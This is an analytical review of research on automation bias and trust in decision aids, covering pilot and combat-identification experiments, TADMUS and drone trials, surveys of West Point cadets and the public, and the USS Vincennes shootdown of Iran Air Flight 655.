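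In their 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated airliners in flights that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the event, so it cannot show that feeling responsible caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more inclined both to check and to feel responsible.

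Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes "remembered" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who tells an inquiry that several readings confirmed the computer's warning may therefore be sincere but wrong, and the inquiry can establish what he saw only from recordings of the displays.

### Watching automation that rarely changes

Omission errors depend on how well people watch the automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for the others that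 share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. In one of the constant conditions reliability was consistently poor, so people may stop watching automation because it behaves predictably, and not only because it has a good record.

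The effect vanished when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability. This supports the view that competing tasks drive complacency. It also suggests that a sailor whose sole job is to watch for identification faults would notice more of them than a tactical action officer who is also following several aircraft and listening to two radio circuits. The result does not prove that the sailor would stay alert for a whole night watch, since even the longest of these experiments lasted about two hours.

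### A second person, training and warnings

On warships, several people already watch the same picture. To test whether working with a partner helps, Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They again flew the simulated flight, during which the aid failed to alert them six times and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems.

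Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 percent. Two people who each missed 31 percent independently would both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. Yet the pairs did no better on either kind of error than the students working alone. Perhaps each partner relied on the other, or the multiplication left the second student with little attention to spare. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but its results give a navy little reason to assume that a second operator doubles the protection.

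Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, another that they must do so, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen word made a significant difference. The group that learned about the errors obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. This training had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to check when the aid gives no instruction.

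Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about remedies in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that both novices and experts show complacency and automation bias, and that automation bias also affects teams. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with theirs if training reduces the bias without removing it. Even her best-informed group obeyed about 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

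### Finding soldiers with an unreliable aid

In cockpit experiments, participants check whether a gauge has moved into the red, which anyone can see. Identifying people or aircraft is harder because the evidence may be unclear. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues asked 91 college students whether a camouflaged soldier appeared in each of 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

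Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability. The average rates were 0.27 for misuse and 0.13 for disuse. What those rates mean in practice depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that misuse is the share of the aid's wrong answers that students accepted and disuse the share of its right answers that they rejected. Applying the average rates to all 226 slides would then give these totals:

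| Aid's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 26 |
| 75% | 15 | 22 |
| 60% | 24 | 18 |

On those assumptions, students with the best aid would lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, even though they accepted bad advice at a higher rate than they rejected good advice. A navy that looked only at how often crews accepted bad advice (the misuse rate) might train them to be more sceptical and end up with more mistakes.

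A student can also agree with a wrong aid without relying on it. Someone who would miss a well-hidden soldier unaided will still miss the soldier when the aid indicates that the slide is empty. The misuse rate therefore probably overstates the aid's influence, and measuring by how much would require a comparison with unaided students on the same slides.

### Aids that answer "friend" or "unknown"

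Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) designed an experiment that comes closer to IFF. According to Du and colleagues, participants used an imperfect identification aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid's "friend" responses were always correct, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral.

People should respond differently to the aid's two answers, much as they should to a valid encrypted reply and a missing one. Averaging the aid's accuracy over both answers would hide this difference, so the researchers analysed them separately.

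Half of the participants were told the aid's positive predictive value, which is the probability that an alert, here the answer "unknown", indicates a real target. This information improved both trust and reliance. The result counts against the idea that people follow automation regardless of what they know about it. At least some misplaced reliance arises because operators haven't been told how likely an ambiguous answer is to indicate a real target.

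The figure is useful only while the mix of friends and enemies stays the same. Suppose there are no neutrals and the aid fails to recognise a quarter of friendly soldiers. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, 80 percent of its "unknown" answers refer to enemies, but with 19 friends for every enemy, only about 17 percent do. An operator who had learned "80 percent" in training would badly overestimate the threat in the second case.

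Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) followed this up by varying how participants saw the probability. They showed it either as a pie chart or as a random mesh (a patch speckled in proportion to the probability), and either with the aid's answer or apart from it. According to Du and colleagues, participants relied on the aid more appropriately and told targets apart better when the probability appeared with the answer and when it was shown as a mesh. A ship's crew may therefore benefit less from seeing the interrogator's reliability on a separate status page than from seeing it next to the track.

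Even an unreliable aid can change whom people shoot at. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a thesis on infantry friendly fire, tested an identification aid for the M16A2 rifle at 100 and 60 percent reliability and at different levels of visibility. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets participants engaged, and this effect depended on visibility. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, and using the aid did not slow them down in practice. The statistics suggest that only about 12 people took part, so the study could easily have failed to detect an effect on missed threats.

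### Which reliability figure people can use

Other researchers told people how reliable an aid was and saw no benefit. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants in a multitask flight simulation that the automation caught either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of malfunctions. These participants did not appear to trust the automation more appropriately or perform better than participants in an earlier study who knew nothing about its reliability. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) asked people to find targets among simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target, but they did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

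Du and colleagues suspected that these results differed partly because the researchers had disclosed different figures. Bagheri and Jamieson gave the hit rate, which can be high even when most alarms are false, as in the airport scanner example. Wang and colleagues gave the probability that an alert was right, which an operator can act on directly. Walliser and colleagues (2016) gave the overall share of correct identifications to people supervising four drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly, and these people used the drones more appropriately and performed better.

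Du and colleagues gave 60 students a simulated surveillance task. In each ten-second trial, students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while a detector searched four drone photographs for a person who counted as a threat. The detector called out "Danger" or stayed silent. Students could open the photographs to check, but they could not see the circle while doing so. Each student did 50 trials with a detector that was right 74 percent of the time and 50 with one that was right 90 percent of the time. Threats appeared in 30 percent of trials.

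One group learned the detector's predictive values, meaning how often an alarm was right and how often silence was right. Another learned the detector's overall accuracy. The third learned the detector's hit rate and correct rejection rate, the share of harmless trials on which it gave no alarm. The figures stayed on screen throughout.

| What students learned | Accepted silence unchecked, 74% detector | Accepted silence unchecked, 90% detector | Total score, 74% detector | Total score, 90% detector |
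|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The less accurate detector shows why an overall figure can mislead. Its overall figure was 74 percent, but it was right 92 percent of the time when it stayed silent and only 54 percent of the time when it raised an alarm. Students who knew only the overall figure checked more than half of the silent trials, almost always unnecessarily. A single reliability figure for all of a ship's identity labels could mislead its crew in the same way.

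The students who did best gained their advantage on the tracking task. All three groups detected threats about equally well, so the right figure mainly helped those students decide when to look away from the crosshair. This may also explain the sonar result. Fletcher and colleagues measured how well people separated targets from noise, and such a study can miss the benefit of saving attention for another task. The explanation is incomplete, because Neyedli and colleagues found that some displays improved people's ability to tell targets apart. The form of the display may matter as well as the figure.

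Research on graded alarms also supports disclosing the chance that an alert is right. Du and colleagues cite several studies in which a system divided its alerts into levels, such as "caution" and the more certain "warning". People generally trusted and followed the more certain alerts more. The steps from "unknown" to "suspect" to "hostile" could work similarly, provided that each label reflects a consistent probability, which it would not if the loss table changed with the alert state.

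### When checking too much is the mistake

Du and colleagues concluded that their students checked alarms too often. Depending on the group, students reported a threat without checking on 18 to 33 percent of alarms from the less accurate detector and 48 to 58 percent of alarms from the more accurate one. The researchers considered the ideal rates to be 54 and 78 percent, matching the share of each detector's alarms that were correct. Some students said that the tracking task was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs.

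The ideal of checking as many alarms as are false is doubtful, because an operator who knows that 46 of 100 alarms are false does not know which 46. Checking 46 at random would catch only about 21 of the false ones. The sensible policy depends on the benefits and drawbacks of a check, and it will often be to check every alarm of a given kind or none.

The scoring rules allow a rough estimate of when checking an alarm was worthwhile. A correct report earned up to five points, falling to zero over ten seconds. Correctly reporting nothing earned five points, and a wrong answer earned none. Suppose a student took one second to report without looking and three seconds with a check, and that checks were always right. Checking would then raise the average score for an alarm from 2.4 points to 4.2 with the less accurate detector, but only from 3.5 to 3.8 with the better one. Each check also lost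 the student some tracking points. So students may have been right to check most of the worse detector's alarms, while many checks on the better one probably lost more points than they gained. The students' accuracy fits this interpretation, since they reached 84 to 86 percent with the detector that was right 74 percent of the time, but did hardly any better with the 90 percent detector than it did alone.

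Clear cases of disuse tend to involve aids whose mistakes people have seen. In an experiment by Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe (2002), which Du and colleagues summarise, participants judged 200 slides for camouflaged soldiers with the help of a computer or a person. Afterwards the researchers told half of them how many errors the aid had made, and this half rated it more favourably than those who relied on memory. The errors had probably stood out more than the many correct answers. Skitka's students, who estimated the reliability of a 94 percent reliable aid at about 82 percent, may have made the same misjudgement, but they still obeyed its wrong instructions.

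Early failures can also do lasting damage to trust. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials while an aid made recommendations. Trust started high and declined when the aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent, but it also declined when reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent. In a further experiment, trust did increase when reliability rose from 70 to 100 percent. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start working with automation only once it is reliable enough. If a navy installs identification software and fixes its worst faults at sea, the crew may still distrust it afterwards.

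### A second aid that performs badly

Operators on a warship receive labels from several systems at once, and a bad label from one may affect how they treat the others. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated search of an office building by unmanned ground vehicles. Participants looked for things such as a terrorist, an unconscious civilian or a bomb. They received recommendations from two partners, which they believed were two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

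Participants could tell good partners from bad ones and adjusted their reliance accordingly. However, when the partners differed in reliability, each one's performance affected how reliable the other seemed and how much participants relied on it. The size and direction of the effect depended on what kind of partners participants believed they had. A faulty system on a ship will therefore not always lower trust in a sound one. If the effect carries over to air defence, though, designers would have a reason to keep systems visibly separate, so that operators do not judge an encrypted IFF reply by the record of an unreliable radar classifier.

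Ross also compared how participants reacted when a human partner or a robot made the same obvious error. In this task, they were less likely to agree with the human's recommendation after the error than with the robot's. A visible mistake will therefore not necessarily turn operators against automation more than against a colleague.

### From the laboratory to a combat information centre

Most of the participants were students who had learned their task that day. The experiments with pilots show that expertise does not remove the problem, but airline pilots' experience is with engines and flight paths, while an air-defence officer trains to question identities and knows that the answer may kill someone. None of the experiments could create the fear of shooting down an airliner, which might make the officer check more, or the fear of losing the ship, which might make him check less.

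The threats were also far too frequent. Du and colleagues included a threat in 30 percent of trials, and at that rate the better detector's alarms were right 78 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of trials had threats, that figure would fall to about 8 percent. Students might then learn to ignore the alarms, or see too few threats to learn anything about how well the detector finds them.

The time scale also differs. Skitka's eight trials took little more than an hour, and each student in Du and colleagues' experiment spent less than 20 minutes on the main task. Du and colleagues also told participants after every trial whether they had been right, so they could adjust quickly. A ship's crew may use an identification system for months without learning whether a particular "unknown" was a friend with a failed transponder.

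Skitka's experiment also simplified the task by using gauges that participants knew never failed. The commission errors are easy to interpret because a student who obeyed the aid against the gauges was always wrong. At sea, the altitude, the flight plan and the radio call can each be wrong or missing, so officers who override the label will sometimes be wrong too. The 65 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often they would accept a false "hostile".

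The most important difference for IFF may be the timing of errors. Du and colleagues note that few studies used a working algorithm, such as the neural network that McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested. Most experimenters instead set hit and false alarm rates and produced errors to match. In Skitka's first experiment, the 12 failures were spread over eight trials. A failed interrogator produces its errors together. It might handle 94 aircraft correctly and then lose the replies of the next six friends. Its average accuracy would still be 94 percent, but that figure would be useless during the fault. When errors are scattered, one mistake gives little reason to doubt the next label, and an operator can reasonably go on relying on the aid. But the first mistake caused by a fault should make the crew doubt every later label that depends on a missing reply.

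Parasuraman and colleagues came closest to testing automation that works well and then fails when they switched an automated routine between high and low reliability every ten minutes. Their participants monitored it better than those whose automation had constant reliability, but they had several periods of low reliability to learn from. A crew whose interrogator fails for the first time after months of good service has experienced constant reliability, the condition in which participants missed the most failures.

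## Simulator trials and surveys with military participants

Researchers have also tested military participants, mainly through simulator trials and survey experiments. In the simulator trials, crews or operators carry out a realistic mission with equipment and a workload close to normal. In the survey experiments, hundreds of people solve short identification problems on a computer.

### A display for the officers who decide

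The US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. One of its projects was a new display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, the two people in the combat information centre with the most say over whether to fire. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display and a trial of it.

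The researchers had first tested experienced officers on existing equipment, in simulated coastal waters full of ambiguous traffic. The officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, mixed up whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario despite new information. In most of these mistakes, the officers had misread or forgotten correct data, which had little to do with trusting an automated label. A better display might prevent such mistakes without changing officers' trust in the computer.

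The new display therefore reduced how much officers had to remember. One panel plotted the selected aircraft's height and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own. Another summarised its speed, height and IFF replies. A third listed the actions that the ship's orders required and when to take them. A panel called Basis for Assessment listed the evidence for and against the system's current assessment of the track as a potential threat, a non-threat or unknown. It also listed missing evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept the assessment, for example that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. An officer who noticed that assumption could send a friendly fighter to inspect the aircraft.

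Eight expert Navy teams tried an early version of the new display in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft to deal with in a short time. Observers noted once a minute whether the two officers were looking at the new display, and they were 66 percent of the time.

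At set points, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios, but did no better near the end, when the threats may have been obvious without it. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but did not issue more warnings or point fire-control radar at more aircraft.

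The teams talked less when they had the display, mainly because they exchanged less basic sensor data. They asked fewer questions to clarify an aircraft's speed or height, its IFF and radar signals, or its identity. Morrison and colleagues regard this as a benefit, and it probably is if the officers were asking only because they could not find or remember a number. But repeated questions also give colleagues a chance to notice mistakes, so a team that talked less might have taken longer to discover an error in the display.

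### Whether showing the evidence improved checking

The officers rated the Basis for Assessment panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, and considered it a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. However, they spent more time on the panels that showed an aircraft's track, its data and the required actions. This fits an earlier study of how such officers work, cited by Morrison and colleagues. In 87 percent of exchanges about what was happening, the officers in that study matched events to something they had seen before, and in 12 percent they built a new explanation from the evidence. A list of arguments for and against is mostly useful for building a new explanation.

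The trial cannot show whether the panel made officers check more. The researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately, so the improvement in defensive actions could have come entirely from the height plot or the list of required actions. A test of checking would also need some wrong assessments, so that the researchers could count how often officers caught them with and without the evidence in view. Morrison and colleagues report no such comparison. The officers did ask for a way to override the system's threat assessments and its ranking of tracks, which is a small sign that they did not simply accept what it told them.

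Another limitation of the result for defensive actions is that it includes no false alarm rate. Experts scored how the teams dealt with tracks that were real threats, which gives only a hit rate in the terms of signal detection theory. The score would rise if the display helped crews tell attackers from airliners, but also if it made them readier to act against everything. The unchanged number of warnings is some evidence against the second explanation, but ruling it out would require a count of actions against harmless aircraft.

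Eight teams were almost certainly too few to provide that count. If crews without the display wrongly fired on a friendly or neutral aircraft in 5 percent of runs, there would be a 44 percent chance of seeing no such mistake in the 16 runs without it. If the display halved that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 16 runs with it would be 67 percent. A trial of this size could easily end with no such mistakes in either condition, however good or bad the display was.

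The scoring may also have been less reliable than it looks. The experts used a modified version of an index of team performance in air defence. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 plan for the programme's last experiment, Johnston, Paris and Smith say that getting raters to agree on what appears to be the same index was a major challenge. They redesigned the form and retrained the raters before using it again.

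Johnston and colleagues planned an experiment that could have shown more directly whether officers consulted the evidence before an engagement. They would compare eight six-person teams on the standard simulator with eight that had the new display and about five and a half hours of training in decision-making and teamwork. An eye tracker would record where the tactical action officer looked, 250 times a second, to measure how long the officer spent on each part of the display during critical minutes. Comparing the two main groups could not have separated the effect of the display from that of the training, although five other teams had already used the display without the training. They were still collecting data when they wrote the paper and reported no results.

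Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* describes two newer aids that the Royal Navy demonstrated on warships during a ten-nation missile defence exercise in 2021. One, from Roke, gives real-time recommendations and alerts to operators who monitor the air picture. The other, from CGI, evaluates threats and proposes which weapons to use against them. An exercise at sea tests an aid with real sensors and real clutter, which a simulator can only imitate. But to measure over-reliance, a navy would have to let the aid give some wrong recommendations and record what the operators did, which is safer in a simulator.

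### Drone operators at the end of a long day

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army trial that varied how often an automated aid was wrong. Each of the 22 drone operators flew a one-hour mission in the Army's own simulator, controlling the sensors of a Gray Eagle drone. The main task was to find a wanted person in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, an automated system raised alerts about enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to look at each location and confirm or reject the alert. The system was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent for the rest.

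Wilson and colleagues had expected a large difference in trust between the two groups, but the groups gave almost the same answers on both of the trial's main trust questionnaires. On one question, operators with the better system were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain. One positive result among several measures is weak evidence, particularly as the researchers used a one-tailed test, which makes a difference in the expected direction more likely to count as significant.

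Fatigue appeared to matter more. The operators had been on duty since about 5.30 in the morning and started the study in the evening. Wilson and colleagues grouped them by how tired they reported feeling afterwards. On the researchers' trust measure, trust in the better system was higher than trust in the poorer one by 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 among the most tired. Tired operators therefore distinguished more sharply between a good system and a poor one, although fatigue might have been expected to make them accept whatever the system told them. Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, people who had lost sleep became more sensitive to an aid's failures.

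The finding is very weak evidence. The six groups, one for each combination of three fatigue levels and two systems, averaged fewer than four people, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the whole pattern. The researchers had planned for 34 participants before the pandemic interrupted recruitment. They did not assign operators to be tired or rested, so those who felt worn out may have differed in other ways, or a frustrating system may itself have tired them. The researchers also recorded how operators used the system, but the published results concern trust and do not show whether tired operators checked fewer alerts.

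### West Point cadets and the public

Surveys can reach many more people than simulator trials. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The public sample came from an earlier survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

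Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the first five of these ten rounds, the features were partly hidden but still visible enough to identify the aircraft. The last five were harder because a feature could be hidden completely.

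After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received advice from a team member. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In the ninth condition, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

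| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. Neither factor affected how often the public changed their answers. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages, because the paper's summary tables give the overall rates of change as 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, about twice the figures in its text.

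Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets do pass the kind of test for over-reliance set out earlier, since they reacted to something that should affect reliance and ignored something that should not. But they were responding to how the adviser was described. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so a "well-tested" adviser was right about half of the time, the same as any other. With only two possible answers, such advice gives no information about which is correct. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and believing the description was reasonable, but the experiment does not show that they could work out how reliable an adviser was.

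The last row of the table is the most direct evidence about automation bias, because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong and the picture gave the answer. The cadets followed the wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because they made only 20 such errors (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent). However, their interval does not overlap with the public's (15.0 to 21.3 percent), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

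The figures may understate the gap. The percentages appear to include rounds in which participants had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not be persuaded to abandon the right one. The public probably had more of these rounds, and therefore fewer opportunities to make this error.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues favour military education as a possible explanation but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets study military technology and the responsible use of AI, and they expect to depend on such systems in combat.

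Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public got 52 percent right in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep an answer when an apparently trained analyst advises otherwise, so changing it is not a sign of bias. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which makes this explanation less likely. However, five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have been incomplete.

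Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the result either. The cadets scored much higher on a combined index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, but once the researchers had separated cadets from the public, a higher score did not predict fewer errors, and neither did general trust in AI. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, even though one group followed wrong advice twice as often as the other. The cadets were more likely both to find AI exciting and to worry that it was dangerous, so a navy that screened operators with a trust questionnaire might learn little about who would accept a false label.

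The groups also differed in their share of men, which was 72 percent among the cadets and 43 percent among the public. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots give wrong answers in confident wording. Kahn and colleagues argue that the interval matters little because the pictures had not changed, but attitudes to AI advice may have. Surveying first-year and final-year cadets in the same month would better test what the academy teaches.

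### The claim that people reject good advice more often

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, which they call algorithm aversion. They put it at 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for the public, compared with 3.9 and 9.0 percent for automation bias calculated on the same basis. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If that were true of air-defence crews, disuse would be a greater danger than over-trust.

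The totals do not support this conclusion. The 702 members of the public made 3,510 easier identifications, and an AI adviser should have appeared in four ninths of them, or 1,560. The reported percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds, which is about the number expected if every round with an AI adviser was counted. They must therefore include rounds in which the participant and the adviser agreed from the start. A participant who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

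A fair measure would include only the rounds in which a participant was wrong and the AI was right. The published totals do not give the number of such rounds, so it is unclear whether cadets neglected good advice. The 44 percent should therefore not be compared with the rate of automation bias as if it measured an equal and opposite fault.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn's full survey covered about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city-dwellers. The researchers expected reliance to rise and then fall with experience: people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would be overconfident in it, and people who know a lot would recognise its limits.

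They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to how often people changed their answers after advice from an AI. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with no background, rose to 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. In their main model, the effect of a background score x on the log-odds of changing an answer (the natural logarithm of the odds) is:

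1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression is greatest when x is about 0.42. The fall beyond that point is less certain than the rise. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so that part of the curve is based on comparatively few people. The 16 percent corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the formula gives about 19 percent, much the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages peaked earlier, at a score of around 0.2.

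A higher rate of changing answers also doesn't necessarily mean more errors. The curve combines people who followed good advice with people who followed bad advice, and those who scored 0.42 may have done more of both. Horowitz and Kahn report a more useful result for people who did poorly in practice and then changed their answers. The share who changed from wrong to right rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. This suggests that people with more background were better at choosing which advice to take, although the researchers present it as a supplementary finding.

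Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets behaved well because they were further along this curve, but the scores fit that explanation poorly. The cadets' average score was 0.41, close to the peak, and the matched public's was 0.25. The curve would predict that cadets changed their answers slightly more often than the public, but they did so about half as often. The comparison is rough because the later study weighted the parts of the index differently, but it suggests that something other than general familiarity with AI explains the cadets' results, perhaps skill at the task itself. In the larger survey, people who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

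### What it would take to combine scale and realism

A simulator can reproduce the conditions in which theory predicts over-reliance, such as several tasks at once and little time, but trials are limited by the number of crews. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the public (8 percent against 18), researchers would need about 180 wrong labels in each condition. If a run could include two wrong labels before the crew became suspicious, they would need 90 runs per condition. At two runs per crew, as in the Navy's trial, that would take 45 crews instead of eight. This assumes that each decision is independent. The number would probably be higher if some crews are consistently more trusting than others.

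The surveys reached that scale by leaving out almost everything that happens on a ship. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes. Participants had no other tasks, no colleagues to consult and nothing to lose by being wrong. They also had no equivalent of calling a pilot by radio or opening another console, so the experiments could measure whether participants gave way to advice but not whether they looked for evidence. Nor could the experiments measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

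Participants in both surveys also had to give an answer before they heard the advice, whereas on a warship the label is often on the screen before an officer has formed any view of the aircraft. People tend to stick to an answer they have already given, so the surveys may well underestimate how often an officer would accept a false "hostile" label.

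## The inquiry into USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system. The evidence only partly supports treating the accident as a case of people trusting a computer too much, though it has become a standard example.

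Most of the evidence on the shootdown comes from the US military's own inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes, its radio recordings and the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty worked for US Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Persian Gulf. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, ran a separate fact-finding investigation.

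### From take-off to impact

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The gunboats had fired on its helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT the cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery began firing at them. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. The task force had orders to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so an operator gave Flight 655 that label.

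At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft had sent a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. A colleague tagged its symbol "F-14" on the large screen. A minute later, Vincennes told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

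Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his crew had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. He then heard that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. At 06:54:05 he turned the firing key, and 38 seconds later the first missile hit the airliner, which was still climbing inside its airway.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| Distance from the ship | Aegis recording | Vincennes's radio warning | What crew members later recalled |
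|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nautical miles | 7,000 feet, 350 knots | 7,000 feet, 350 knots | 8,000 to 9,000 feet |
| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet, 360 knots | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | 9,000 to 10,500 feet; some remembered a descent |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet, 370 knots | None | 11,000 feet, or 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles (launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 385 knots, shortly before | 10,000 feet and falling, or 6,000 to 8,000 feet; 445 knots |

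The radio warnings are especially useful because the ship taped them. In them, operators gave the aircraft's correct, rising altitude while addressing it as an Iranian fighter. The reports of increasing speed were also partly right. The airliner accelerated from 232 knots soon after take-off to 385 knots at missile launch, but never reached 445.

Each operator's console had a small numerical read-out of the selected track's altitude, speed and transponder code. The four large screens in front of the senior officers showed position, course, speed and labels, but could not show live altitude. Aegis received only one identity code from the airliner, 6760 in the civil Mode 3/A. Several crew members remembered other codes, particularly 6675. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall.

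### How the military code became attached to the airliner

Aegis automatically interrogated air tracks about once a minute, in military and civil modes, and its software matched the replies to tracks. It never matched a military reply to Flight 655. The supervisor saw the F-14 code, 1100 in Mode 2, on a separate device, the remote control indicator. The software did not always match this device's replies to a track, so he had to decide which aircraft had sent them.

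When an operator selected a track, the indicator read replies from a narrow band of range around that track, called the gate, which did not then follow the track as it moved. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield. If a military aircraft there replied in Mode 2, his indicator would have shown its code while he had the airliner selected.

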